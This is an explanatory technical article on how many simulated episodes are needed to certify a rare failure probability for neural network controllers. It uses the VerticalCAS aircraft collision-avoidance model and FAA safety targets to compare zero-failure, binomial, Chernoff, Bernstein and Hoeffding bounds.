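# How many trials it takes to certify a rare failure probability in a neural control system

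## What is being certified, and what counts as a sample

A neural control system is a machine controlled by a neural network. At short, regular intervals, the network receives measurements of the machine's situation and returns an action, such as turning the wheel, opening the throttle or climbing. Engineers train such networks for aircraft, cars, spacecraft and robots, and somebody has to show that a network fails rarely enough before anyone relies on it. In aviation, failures must be very rare. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the current rate for jet airliners at about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours.

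One way to certify that a neural control system rarely fails is to run the whole system many times in simulation, count the failures, and use the count to calculate an upper limit on the failure probability. The number of runs needed depends on what counts as a run, what counts as a failure, and what kind of claim the tester wants to make.

### The closed loop

The running example is VerticalCAS, an open-source collision-avoidance controller. Its designers modelled it loosely on ACAS X, the successor to the collision-avoidance system that airliners must carry today. ACAS X looks up its advice in a large numeric table. The reason to use neural networks instead is that they cut the storage by a factor of about 1,000.

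*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) describes the model in full. It has two aircraft, the "ownship" (which carries the system) and the "intruder". The state has five parts: the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship (h), the vertical speed of each aircraft, the seconds until the two are within 500 feet of each other horizontally (τ), and the last advisory the pilot received. The model advances in one-second steps.

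1. A network takes the state as input and scores nine possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" through "do not climb" to "strengthen climb to at least 2,500 feet per minute". The pilot gets the one with the highest score.
2. Both aircraft accelerate up or down, partly at random. The intruder's acceleration is −g/8, 0 or +g/8 with equal chance. The ownship's pilot responds one second late, and 20% of the time accelerates in the direction opposite to the advisory.
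3. The relative altitude becomes h + (v₁ + ½a₁) − (v₀ + ½a₀), where v and a are vertical speed and acceleration, with 1 for the intruder and 0 for the ownship. τ falls by one, and the cycle starts again from the new state.

Engineers call this a closed loop because the network's output changes its own next input. The random accelerations are disturbances. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes a more general model, in which disturbances can also corrupt the observation, meaning what the sensors pass to the controller. VerticalCAS instead gives its networks the exact state.

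An **episode** is one run of the loop from a random start to a fixed end. Here, each episode begins at τ = 40 and stops 40 steps later.

Drawing an episode at random requires a distribution of starting states as well as of disturbances. The VerticalCAS model specifies the accelerations but not how often each kind of encounter begins. For real airspace, that information comes from encounter models. The review by Katz and colleagues describes a set that researchers built from nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States. One probabilistic network generates the initial geometry of the two aircraft, and another generates how it changes from step to step. The **nominal distribution** is the assumed distribution of starting states and disturbances in operation. Running more episodes does not test whether it resembles the traffic an aircraft will meet.

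Next comes the failure indicator F, which is 1 if the episode violates the safety requirement and 0 otherwise. For VerticalCAS the failure is a near mid-air collision: less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically. In the model that means |h| < 100 at τ = 0. It is a proxy. The estimated chance that a near mid-air collision is an actual collision is below one in ten, but the proxy lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point. The **failure probability** is then

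p = P(F = 1) = E[F],

for an episode from the nominal distribution. So p belongs to the network, the aircraft model and the nominal distribution together. The same nine networks would have a different p in different airspace.

F should be defined more carefully than it usually is. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for testing controllers whose internals the tester cannot see. In its simulation of an ant-like robot, one controller failed to complete its task in only 1.5% of episodes but broke the safety limit in 99.8%. Conversely, a controller that ends every episode immediately never breaks a safety limit, but it doesn't complete its task either. *CORE-RL* therefore sets F = 1 if the controller fails its task or breaks the safety limit.

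F also discards information. Encounters that end with 110 feet and 3,000 feet of vertical separation both give F = 0. A **failure score** preserves this difference by measuring how close an episode came to failure. For VerticalCAS, the final |h| can serve as the score. It is a version of the miss distance, which *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes as a common choice for collision problems. (Sign conventions vary. In Delecki and colleagues, a higher score means closer to failure.) Counting failures requires only F, but more sophisticated methods rely heavily on the score.

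### Finding a failure, estimating p, certifying a bound

People run simulations for at least three purposes, and it is easy to take the result of one for the result of another.

Falsification means searching for any start and any disturbances that make the system violate its requirement, and it can be very quick. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers an annual friendly competition between verification tools, in which one problem is a variant of VerticalCAS. With the intruder about 130 feet below and the ownship descending at 25.5 feet per second, the tool JuliaReach found a violation in 0.3 milliseconds. An engineer would want to know about that violation, but it gives no information about how often encounters start that way, so p could still be large or small. A search that finds no violation doesn't give a value for p either. Some methods look for the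 most likely failure instead of just any failure, which Corso and colleagues treat as a separate task, but p is the total probability of all failure paths, not the probability of one.

An estimate of p is a best guess at its value. The simplest is the number of failures divided by the number of episodes, N. When failures are rare, researchers often alter the simulation to make them more frequent, then correct the estimate for the change. With either method, the tester can't tell from the estimate alone whether it is above or below the true value.

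Delecki and colleagues show how badly this can go. They compared estimation methods on four simulated systems whose failure probabilities lay between about 2 and 7 in 100,000. Each method got ten trials of 50,000 episodes, and the reference value came from ten million ordinary episodes. On an aircraft collision-avoidance problem with p ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, an existing method based on reinforcement learning came out 91% too low on average, with a spread of only 10 percentage points. It was putting p at roughly 2 in a million when the truth was 22 in a million, and doing so consistently. Anyone who judged the estimate by how well repeated trials agreed would have felt reassured. On a pendulum that can fall left or right, another method came out 54% low with a spread of 5 points, because it sampled falls to one side only. (The method that Delecki and colleagues propose stayed within about 6% on average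 on all four systems, so the problem is not hopeless. But they could check this only because they had the reference value.)

Plain counting has no such bias, but its estimates are very noisy. At p = 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, a campaign of 50,000 episodes produces 1.1 failures on average, so about a third of such campaigns have no failures and give an estimate of zero.

To certify a controller, the tester chooses an error rate δ and a **target** ε that the failure probability per episode, p, must not exceed. The tester then uses the episodes to compute an upper bound U on p that is correct with **confidence** 1−δ, and the controller passes only if U ≤ ε. Aviation targets are usually given per flight hour, so the tester must first convert them to targets per episode.

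The results of GS and colleagues, who required a failure probability of at most 0.05, show how certification differs from estimation. A controller for a simulated car failed in 460 of 10,000 episodes. Its estimated failure probability was 0.0460, but it did not qualify because the upper bound was 0.0510. In the same experiments, an ant controller committed no safety violations in 10,000 episodes. Its estimated violation rate was zero, but the upper bound was 0.0004, which is 400 times a target of 10⁻⁶.

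GS and colleagues tested each controller under nine noise settings and wanted all nine bounds to hold together with 90% confidence, so they divided δ = 0.1 by nine. If they had tested the car under this setting alone, at δ = 0.1, the same 460 failures would have given a bound of about 0.049, and the car would have passed.

### What the confidence refers to

That result looks odd if confidence is a fact about the car. It makes sense once confidence is a fact about the test.

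The failure probability p is fixed but unknown, while the bound U is random because it depends on which episodes the campaign draws. GS and colleagues guarantee coverage, meaning that the bound is correct with probability at least 1−δ, whatever the true p and the number of episodes. With δ = 0.05, if the entire campaign were repeated a thousand times, at most about 50 of the bounds would fall below the true p.

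The test's δ bounds the probability that an unsafe controller passes, which is different from the probability that a controller that passed is unsafe. Suppose a workshop trains 1,000 controllers, all slightly worse than the target, and tests each at δ = 0.05. Up to about 50 will pass, and all of those are unsafe, even though the test meets its error bound. If another workshop builds only excellent controllers, every one that passes is safe, yet its certificates look identical to the first workshop's. Concluding that a certified controller is probably safe therefore requires a further assumption about how common unsafe controllers were before the test, which the test episodes do not provide.

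A certificate from sampling limits how often the procedure passes a controller that it should reject, which is weaker than certainty. If a guarantee means certainty, the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues is right to list probability estimation among the techniques that give no guarantee, since it does not cover every possible scenario.

### Why the unit is the episode

A thousand simulated encounters count as a thousand tests, not 40,000, even though the network makes 40 decisions in each. The decisions within an encounter are not independent, because the altitudes, speeds and last advisory at each second carry over from the second before.

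Suppose that in 1% of encounters the aircraft are dangerously close for the full 40 seconds, and in the rest they never are. A tester runs 25 encounters, sees 1,000 seconds without trouble, and treats the seconds as independent trials. That gives an upper bound of about 0.3% at δ = 0.05, but the true rate is 1% of seconds. The chance that 25 encounters include no dangerous ones is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%, so the tester's "95% confidence" bound would be wrong in about 78% of such tests.

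The tester has to make the episodes independent. GS and colleagues draw a fresh initial state and separate noise for each one, and reset the simulator so that nothing carries over. The controller must also stay the same throughout. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) states this condition for a neural controller with a conventional backup, where the policy and the solver settings are fixed before the test episodes are drawn. That system decides at every time step whether to accept the network's proposal, but the analysis reduces each episode to one number between 0 and 1 and applies its bound to n episodes. An episode that the system fails to complete gets the worst possible value on the cost measure. Dropping such episodes would make the controller look better than it is.

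If episodes are independent and the controller doesn't change, the number of failures k follows a binomial distribution with only two parameters, N and p. The size of the network therefore doesn't affect how many episodes a given claim requires. A controller with a billion weights needs the same number as one with 125 hidden units, although each episode will take longer to simulate. This surprises people who know bounds from learning theory, where a richer class of networks usually needs more data. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) contains both kinds of guarantee. It bounds training loss using covering numbers, which measure how rich the class of networks is, but that bound by itself certifies nothing about the closed loop. The closed-loop certificate comes from independent test runs of the finished controller.

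The exemption no longer applies if someone uses the test episodes to adjust the controller, because those episodes are then not an independent check. The number of samples needed does not have to depend on the dimension of the state either. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) proves this even for a harder setting, where the samples are also used to fit the safety certificate.

### Why sample at all

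The alternative is sound verification, which proves a property for every starting state in a given set. The 2026 competition gives a fair picture of what it can handle. Sasaki and colleagues report results for four tools on 12 problems, with networks of at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The tools solved many of the problems within seconds. A spacecraft-docking problem went unsolved for another year, although its network has only two hidden layers of 256 neurons. It is hard because it includes a nonlinear speed limit that depends on the distance to the other craft. For VerticalCAS, the tools started from a band of altitudes only four feet wide and assumed a single fixed rule for how the pilot accelerates, whereas the original problem allows several choices each second.

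Those results are yes-or-no, which is often not useful when accelerations are random, because some very unlikely sequence will nearly always lead to a collision. In their 2021 study, Katz and colleagues computed a sound upper bound on the probability. They divided the state space into small cells, used a verification tool to find every advisory the networks could give in each cell, and assumed the worst one. After about ten days on nine processor cores, they could guarantee that the probability of a near mid-air collision was below 0.0605 from any state at τ = 40. This bound holds even for the worst starting state, with both aircraft descending fast, so it is a stricter claim than a bound on the average p. They expected more computing power to tighten the bound, but it would have to be about 60,000 times smaller to meet a target of 10⁻⁶.

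## From a target per flight hour to a target per episode

Aviation regulators limit the probability of the worst failures to about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The matching target per encounter for VerticalCAS can be 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, depending on one assumption about traffic.

### Where 10⁻⁹ comes from

The figure goes back to Concorde. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the history. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that 10% of them came from the design of aircraft systems. It concluded that all systems together should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking a total over every possible hazard proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an airplane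 has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982, and the numbers have not changed since. The 10⁻⁹ figure is one condition's share of the total allowed risk, not a measured boundary between safe and unsafe. It comes from an order-of-magnitude accident rate, a rough estimate and an assumption that made the analysis manageable. If a fleet of 1,000 airplanes flies 60,000 hours each, a condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour is expected to occur 0.06 times over the life of the fleet. If all 100 conditions are at that limit, the expected total is six.

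A failure condition is a state of the airplane caused by failures or errors, such as the loss of traffic alerts. The limit on its probability depends on how bad the consequences would be.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ |
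| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ |

These are all "on the order of" limits. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, the FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times higher, because data on component failures are imprecise. The circular contains no confidence level for the limits, so the tester has to choose δ.

Meeting the number is also not enough. No single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophic condition, and a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is insufficient if experience indicates that the condition can occur. The FAA offers the numbers for hazards that engineers can control statistically and does not treat them as goals for the accident rate.

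Software has traditionally had no target failure probability. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that engineers apply probabilities to hardware and rely on a strict development process to keep errors out of software. The process gets stricter as the consequences of an error get worse, up to development assurance level (DAL) A. Researchers are already looking at neural systems for that level, as in the FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026). Pai expects regulators to require numerical targets for learned components too, but finds that current guidance doesn't specify how to turn a safety target into a requirement on the network.

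Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that a wrong collision avoidance advisory could send the pilot towards the intruder, with potentially catastrophic results. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) assess a camera system that detects other aircraft, as part of a joint project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean. They class an undetected failure in the presence of a threat as hazardous if the system only advises a pilot, who may still notice, and as catastrophic if the aircraft flies itself. A version of VerticalCAS that only advises might therefore face a limit of 10⁻⁷, but the running example uses the stricter 10⁻⁹.

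### From hours to flights

The **average probability per flight hour** is the predicted number of times a failure condition will occur over the operating life of all airplanes of a type, divided by their total flight hours. The FAA explains that engineers normally calculate it by dividing the probability of the condition on a typical flight of mean duration by that duration.

Call the hourly limit q. What it implies for one episode depends on when the system acts.

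| When the system acts | Conversion | Target for q = 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout a flight of T hours | q × T | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, for T = 2.5 |
| In one phase of each flight | q × 1 hour | 10⁻⁹ per flight |
| In encounters, at r per hour | q ÷ r | 10⁻⁶ per encounter, for r = 10⁻³ |
| In encounters, with no credit for rarity | q × 1 hour | 10⁻⁹ per encounter |
| At every control step, K per hour | q ÷ K | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step, at 10 steps per second |

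The first row suits a controller that can fail at any time, such as one that holds the airplane level. An episode is then a complete flight, and a longer flight is allowed a higher failure probability. Simulating 40-second slices instead leaves the total simulated time needed about the same, because each of the 90 slices in an hour gets a ninetieth of the hourly limit, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹. Testing in slices can also miss failures that build up slowly. The FAA's example is a fluid leak that becomes critical only on flights longer than average, and a small drift in a navigation estimate could affect a neural controller in the same way.

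Landing is different because it happens once per flight, however long the flight is. If an engineer divided the risk of a landing failure by the full duration of the flight, the same system would be allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per landing on a ten-hour flight but only 10⁻⁹ on a one-hour flight, although the landing is equally dangerous on both. The FAA rules this out by applying the requirement per flight when a failure matters only in certain phases. The engineer then converts the probability per flight to an hourly figure by dividing by one hour, whatever the actual duration.

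### Encounters and the credit for rarity

VerticalCAS protects against something that happens on few flights. If encounters occur at a rate of r per flight hour, and each leads to a failure with probability p, failures occur at a rate of r × p per hour. Keeping that below q requires

p ≤ ε = q ÷ r.

The running example assumes one encounter per thousand flight hours, so r = 10⁻³ and the target is 10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per encounter. This value of r is not measured, and any error in it puts the hourly failure rate off by the same factor. If encounters are three times as common, a controller that just meets 10⁻⁶ per encounter fails three times as often per hour as the limit allows.

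Fewer than one in ten near mid-air collisions is an actual collision, so someone who counted only collisions as catastrophic could argue for a looser target of about 10⁻⁵. The running example does not use that factor because it treats the near miss as the event to prevent.

The definition of an encounter can be broad or narrow, but it has to be the same for the encounter rate r and the failure probability p. The two numbers often come from different people, who estimate r from radar data and p from a simulator. Suppose r counts only passes in which the aircraft would come dangerously close without an advisory, while nine-tenths of the simulated encounters are harmless. A failure probability of 10⁻⁶ in the simulator then means 10⁻⁵ in the dangerous encounters, and the hourly rate is 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit. Counting the harmless passes in r as well would fix the calculation by raising r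 to 10⁻² and lowering the target for p to 10⁻⁷.

A regulator might accept the division by r, because the circular uses the same logic. For a system that protects against some event, the FAA wants the assessment to combine the probability that the protection fails with the probability of the event. But for a condition that the airplane is designed to handle, such as flight in cloud or landing in very poor visibility, an applicant should usually assume a probability of 1.

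Another appendix lists exceptions, with probabilities that an applicant may use without further justification. It gives 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for the most severe gusts covered by the design rules, 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour for a fire in a cargo compartment, and a probability of 1 for ordinary icing. It gives no rate for traffic encounters, so an applicant who wanted to use 10⁻³ would have to support it with statistically valid data or service experience, and get the regulator's agreement early. The applicant would also have to show that the encounter and the system's failure are independent, or account for the dependence. Estimating p by simulating realistic encounters partly meets this requirement, because p is then the probability of failure given an encounter.

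Without that agreement, the analyst has to assume that the encounter happens. Treating the encounter like a landing gives it a target of 10⁻⁹ and raises the required number of failure-free episodes a thousandfold.

The choice of data can matter just as much. For flight conditions that require a stall warning, the appendix gives 10⁻² per flight from in-service observation and 4 × 10⁻⁶ per flight from a Dutch study. Targets based on these two figures would differ by a factor of 2,500.

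Dividing by the rate of a very rare event can also give a target that is far too weak. With cargo fires at 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, q ÷ r is about 0.03, so a fire-protection system could fail in one fire out of 35 and still meet the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA therefore sets a minimum standard for systems that protect against such events without a backup. Any single failure that disables the protection should meet the standard for major conditions, on the order of 10⁻⁵ per hour or less.

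That floor applies only in limited cases. The FAA generally does not accept a single failure that combines with an operating condition to produce a catastrophe. If a neural controller works alone and one wrong advisory is enough to turn an encounter into a collision, showing that p is below 10⁻⁶ resolves the statistical question but not the objection to single failures.

The classification by Cima and colleagues further limits the credit. They class an undetected loss of traffic alerts on an autonomous aircraft as catastrophic if there is a threat and hazardous if there is none, because the aircraft is then one external event away from a catastrophe. If the loss lasts about an hour and encounters occur at 10⁻³ per hour, the catastrophic limit alone would allow one such loss per million hours, but the hazardous limit allows only one per 10 million. The rarity of encounters therefore relaxes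 the target by a factor of 100, not 1,000.

They also class a misleading detection as catastrophic on an autonomous aircraft, since it could lead to a command to pitch down close to the ground. This failure can happen with no intruder nearby, so there is no encounter rate to divide by, and a test consisting only of encounters would never sample it.

### Down to a single control step

A controller makes many decisions per hour, so it is tempting to carry the conversion one step further. The starting point is the formula that the FAA uses for hardware components: if a component has a constant failure rate λ, the probability that it fails within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt). Let P be the failure probability allowed over t hours, and let the controller take K steps per hour. Solving for λ and dividing by K gives a limit per step:

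p_step = −ln(1 − P) ÷ (Kt).

For small P, −ln(1 − P) is almost exactly P, so this amounts to dividing P by K, the number of steps. At 10 steps per second, K is 36,000 per hour, and a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour becomes about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step. In VerticalCAS, 10⁻⁶ per encounter over 40 steps becomes 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per step.

Testing single steps is attractive because putting one state into a network takes far less computation than simulating an encounter. But the formula was derived for hardware that either works or has failed, with the same chance of failing at every moment. A neural controller that gives a wrong advisory one second may give a right one the next, or it may keep giving wrong ones.

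If one bad step always meant a failed episode, the calculation would at least err on the safe side. The probability that any of 40 steps is bad is at most the sum of the 40 separate probabilities, whether or not the steps are independent, but it can be far lower. In the earlier case, 1% of encounters are dangerous for all 40 seconds and the rest never are. Treating the seconds as independent predicts that 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%, of encounters contain a dangerous second, when only 1% do. A tester who insisted on the per-step limit would reject controllers that are good enough.

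### When a failure takes several errors

The calculation errs in the dangerous direction when a system fails only after several errors, and Pai provides a worked case. The system uses a camera to warn pilots who are taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. A malfunction counts as minor, so the limit is 10⁻³ per hour. An earlier safety assessment had divided this among the parts of the system and given 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Assuming two signs on an average four-hour flight, Pai works with half of that, 2 × 10⁻⁴. (Pai calls this a limit per taxi operation, but since the halving is for two signs, it makes more sense as a limit per sign.)

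Next, Pai derives what the network has to achieve on each image:

1. With a taxi speed of up to 30 knots, detection from no more than 85 metres away and three seconds for the pilot to react, the system has time to examine 12 images.
2. Conventional software after the network confirms a sign if the network has detected it in at least 6 of the 12. The system therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more.
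3. If the network misses the sign in each image independently with probability u, the chance of 7 or more misses is the sum of C(12, m) uᵐ (1 − u)¹²⁻ᵐ for m from 7 to 12, where C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose m images out of 12.
4. This sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ at u ≈ 0.124. Pai rounds down and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1.

The result looks remarkable because a network that misses one sign in ten becomes part of a system that misses about one in 20,000. A miss rate of 0.1 is easy to measure, and Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images are enough to estimate the network's error rate to within 0.012 at δ = 10⁻³.

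However, this gain depends entirely on independence, and consecutive images of the same sign are not independent. Suppose low sun blinds the camera on 1% of approaches, and the network then misses the sign in 90% of images. On all other approaches it misses the sign in 9.2% of images. The average miss rate is 10%, so the network meets its requirement. But on nearly every approach with low sun, it misses the sign in at least 7 of the 12 images, so the system fails on about 1% of approaches overall, which is 50 times the limit. In the extreme case, where the network misses the sign in either all 12 images or none, the system fails on 10% of approaches.

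Pai admits that the images are correlated. The defence is that independence serves only to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify the finished system on realistic, correlated sequences. This works if they check the requirement on missed signs as well as the requirement on individual images, which Pai does ask for. Pai also argues that the requirements on the network meet the safety target by construction, and that goes too far, since the network in the low-sun example meets its miss rate and the system still fails. (The analysis also leaves out false alarms, which makes the requirements too lenient, as Pai acknowledges.)

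Cima and colleagues explain why errors might or might not come in runs. Sometimes a network fails on one particular image, and changing a single pixel would correct the error. The next frame is slightly different, so an error there is no more likely than usual. In other cases the aircraft has entered conditions where there was little training data or the task is harder. The next frame comes from the same conditions, so the errors continue.

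Cima and colleagues' design limits the network to single images and leaves everything that depends on time to conventional tracking software, partly to stop a small error rate from building up over time. But such trackers usually assume that errors in successive frames are uncorrelated, and that assumption fails where training data are thin. They therefore want developers to check average errors separately in different parts of the operating space, because a good overall average can hide a bad region. This check would find the low-sun network's problem, but only if someone had thought to test low sun separately. The detailed analysis of their own tracker is confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the filtering helps.

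### What feedback adds

In the sign example, the correlation comes from the scene. Until the system raises an alert, the network's outputs don't affect which images the camera records. A controller in a feedback loop changes its own later inputs, which makes the conversion from steps to episodes worse in two ways.

First, the effect of an error depends on the decisions that follow. Suppose a wrong advisory makes the ownship accelerate the wrong way for one second at g/8, about 4 feet per second squared. This puts it 2 feet off course, with an error of 4 feet per second in its vertical speed. If the next advisory reverses the acceleration, the aircraft settles about 4 feet from where it would have been, which hardly matters. If no correction comes in the remaining 30 seconds, the difference grows to about 122 feet, which is more than the 100-foot separation below which an encounter counts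 as a near mid-air collision. Because the same wrong advisory can be harmless or decisive, nobody can label it a failure when it happens, so a single step has no well-defined failure probability to multiply.

Second, the error rate per step depends on which states the controller meets, and in a complete episode its own advisories help determine those states. To measure the rate without running the loop, a tester needs a list of states, perhaps recorded while the older table-based logic was giving advisories. The network may do very well on those states, but once it gives an advisory that the table would not have given, the aircraft moves towards states that are rare in the recording or missing from it. If training data are thin there too, further errors become more likely, and each can take the aircraft further from the recorded states. The tester has therefore measured the error rate on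 a different set of flights from those the network would produce.

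## How many failure-free episodes a claim needs

Certifying VerticalCAS requires testing complete encounters, because single steps are not enough. The target failure probability ε is 10⁻⁶ per encounter, or 10⁻⁹ without credit for the rarity of encounters. The smallest test that can support either claim is a fixed number of episodes without a failure.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a controller's failure probability is just above ε, so the test ought to reject it. Each episode ends safely with a probability of about 1 − ε, and N independent episodes all end safely with a probability of about (1 − ε)^N. A worse controller has an even smaller chance. If the tester passes only controllers that get through all N episodes without a failure, an unacceptable one passes with a probability below (1 − ε)^N. Keeping that within the error rate δ requires

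(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, or N ≥ ln(1/δ) ÷ −ln(1 − ε).

For small ε, −ln(1 − ε) is almost exactly ε, which leaves the **zero-failure rule**:

N ≈ ln(1/δ) ÷ ε.

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, so the tester needs 3.0 million failure-free episodes for a target of 10⁻⁶ and 3.0 billion for 10⁻⁹. Conversely, after N episodes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule applies to anything that either fails or doesn't. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the same figure of three billion runs for ordinary software with a target of 10⁻⁹.

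The rule also explains why GS and colleagues got an upper bound of 0.0004 for the ant controller, which had no safety violations in 10,000 episodes. They divided a total δ of 0.1 evenly among nine noise settings, so δ for each setting was 0.1/9, or 1/90, and ln 90 ÷ 10,000 is just under 0.00045.

N grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so higher confidence takes relatively few extra episodes. For a target failure probability of 10⁻⁶, 90% confidence takes 2.3 million episodes, 99% takes 4.6 million and 99.9% takes 6.9 million. Cutting δ from one in 20 to one in a million takes only 4.6 times as many episodes. But N is proportional to 1/ε, so a failure probability target ten times lower takes ten times as many.

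A tester with too few episodes also can't compensate by accepting less confidence. Even at 50% confidence, a target of 10⁻⁶ takes about 690,000 failure-free episodes. With 100,000, the tester could claim 10⁻⁶ with only about 10% confidence, which is too low to be useful.

### When some episodes fail

A failure doesn't have to end the tester's hopes, but it raises the price. If k of the N episodes fail, the **exact binomial bound** U is the solution of

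Σ C(N, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)^(N−i) = δ, summed over i from 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the failure probability were U. For any p above U, that probability would be below δ, so the bound excludes those values. When k = 0, the sum has only the term (1 − U)^N, which gives the zero-failure rule. Clopper and Pearson published the method in 1934, and GS and colleagues used it for their controllers.

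For rare failures, the product N × ε depends almost entirely on k and δ. At 95% confidence it takes these values:

| Failures seen (k) | N × ε | Episodes for ε = 10⁻⁶ | Observed rate k/N, as a share of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 million | 0% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 million | 21% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 6.3 million | 32% |
| 5 | 10.5 | 10.5 million | 48% |
| 10 | 17.0 | 17.0 million | 59% |

(These are one-sided bounds. Software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which spends half of δ on a lower limit that certification doesn't need. Its upper end is really a 97.5% bound, and a failure-free test then takes 3.7 million episodes instead of 3.0 million.)

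In *CORE-RL*, GS and colleagues calculate the counts for a much easier claim, a failure probability of at most 0.05 with 90% confidence. With no failures, the tester needs 45 episodes, because 0.95⁴⁵ is 0.099, just under δ = 0.1, while 0.95⁴⁴ is 0.105. One failure raises the count to 77, two to 105, five to 184 and ten to 306. For a target of 10⁻⁶ at the same confidence, the counts are about 50,000 times larger, ranging from 2.3 million to 15.4 million.

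The first failure adds 32 episodes to the number required, and later failures add fewer. Between 50 and 100 failures, the required number rises from 1,202 to 2,275, or about 21 episodes per failure. The increase per failure can't fall below 20, which is 1/ε, because a controller that failed more than once every 20 episodes would exceed the target failure rate.

A controller can pass a test for the 5% target with an observed failure rate of 4.4% if the test allows 100 failures. Passing with an observed rate closer to 5% takes many more episodes. The car controller that narrowly missed the target after 10,000 episodes had an observed rate of 4.6%, and would have needed roughly 15,500 episodes to pass at that rate.

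The Wald interval, a formula that many people learn first, is unusable when no episode has failed. For k failures in N episodes, its upper bound is the observed rate p̂ = k/N plus a multiple of √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N). With no failures, both terms are zero, so the upper bound is zero even after a single episode. Similar shortcuts appear in specialist software. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) surveyed tools that estimate probabilities by random simulation. Of the eight that offered intervals for a fixed number of runs, three used a default method whose intervals can miss the true probability more often than the stated confidence level allows.

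### Bounds that need more episodes

Many papers on learned controllers use Hoeffding's inequality instead of the exact bound, and for rare failures the difference is enormous. The inequality concerns N independent outcomes between 0 and 1 with mean p. The probability that their average falls short of p by t or more is at most e^(−2Nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the upper bound

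U = k/N + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2N).

Even with no failures, getting U down to ε takes

N = ln(1/δ) ÷ (2ε²).

At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.5 × 10¹² failure-free episodes to certify a failure probability below 10⁻⁶, and about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ for 10⁻⁹. The exact binomial bound requires about 3 million episodes for 10⁻⁶, which is 500,000 times fewer, and about 3 billion for 10⁻⁹, which is 500 million times fewer.

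Hoeffding's inequality requires more episodes than necessary because it doesn't take into account how small the variance of a rare failure is. It holds for any outcomes between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for fair coin flips, whose variance of ¼ is the largest possible. A failure indicator with p = 10⁻⁶ has a variance of about 10⁻⁶, which is 250,000 times smaller. The number of heads in three million coin flips typically varies by almost 900, while the number of failures in three million episodes typically varies by about two.

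Bounds that use the variance avoid most of this. The relative Chernoff bound limits the chance that the observed rate falls short of p by a fraction γ of p:

P(k/N ≤ (1 − γ)p) ≤ e^(−γ²Np/2).

Seeing no failures means γ = 1, so the tester needs N = 2 ln(1/δ) ÷ ε, twice the exact count.

The empirical Bernstein bound estimates the variance from the data. In the form that Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, apply to a neural controller, it is

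U = k/N + √(2σ̂² ln(2/δ) ÷ N) + 7 ln(2/δ) ÷ (3(N − 1)),

where σ̂² is the observed variance. With no failures, σ̂² is zero and only the last term remains. It shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so the count is again proportional to 1/ε.

| Bound, with no failures at 95% | Formula for N | ε = 10⁻⁶ | ε = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | ln(1/δ) ÷ ε | 3.0 million | 3.0 billion |
| Relative Chernoff | 2 ln(1/δ) ÷ ε | 6.0 million | 6.0 billion |
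| Empirical Bernstein | 7 ln(2/δ) ÷ (3ε) | 8.6 million | 8.6 billion |
| Hoeffding | ln(1/δ) ÷ (2ε²) | 1.5 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

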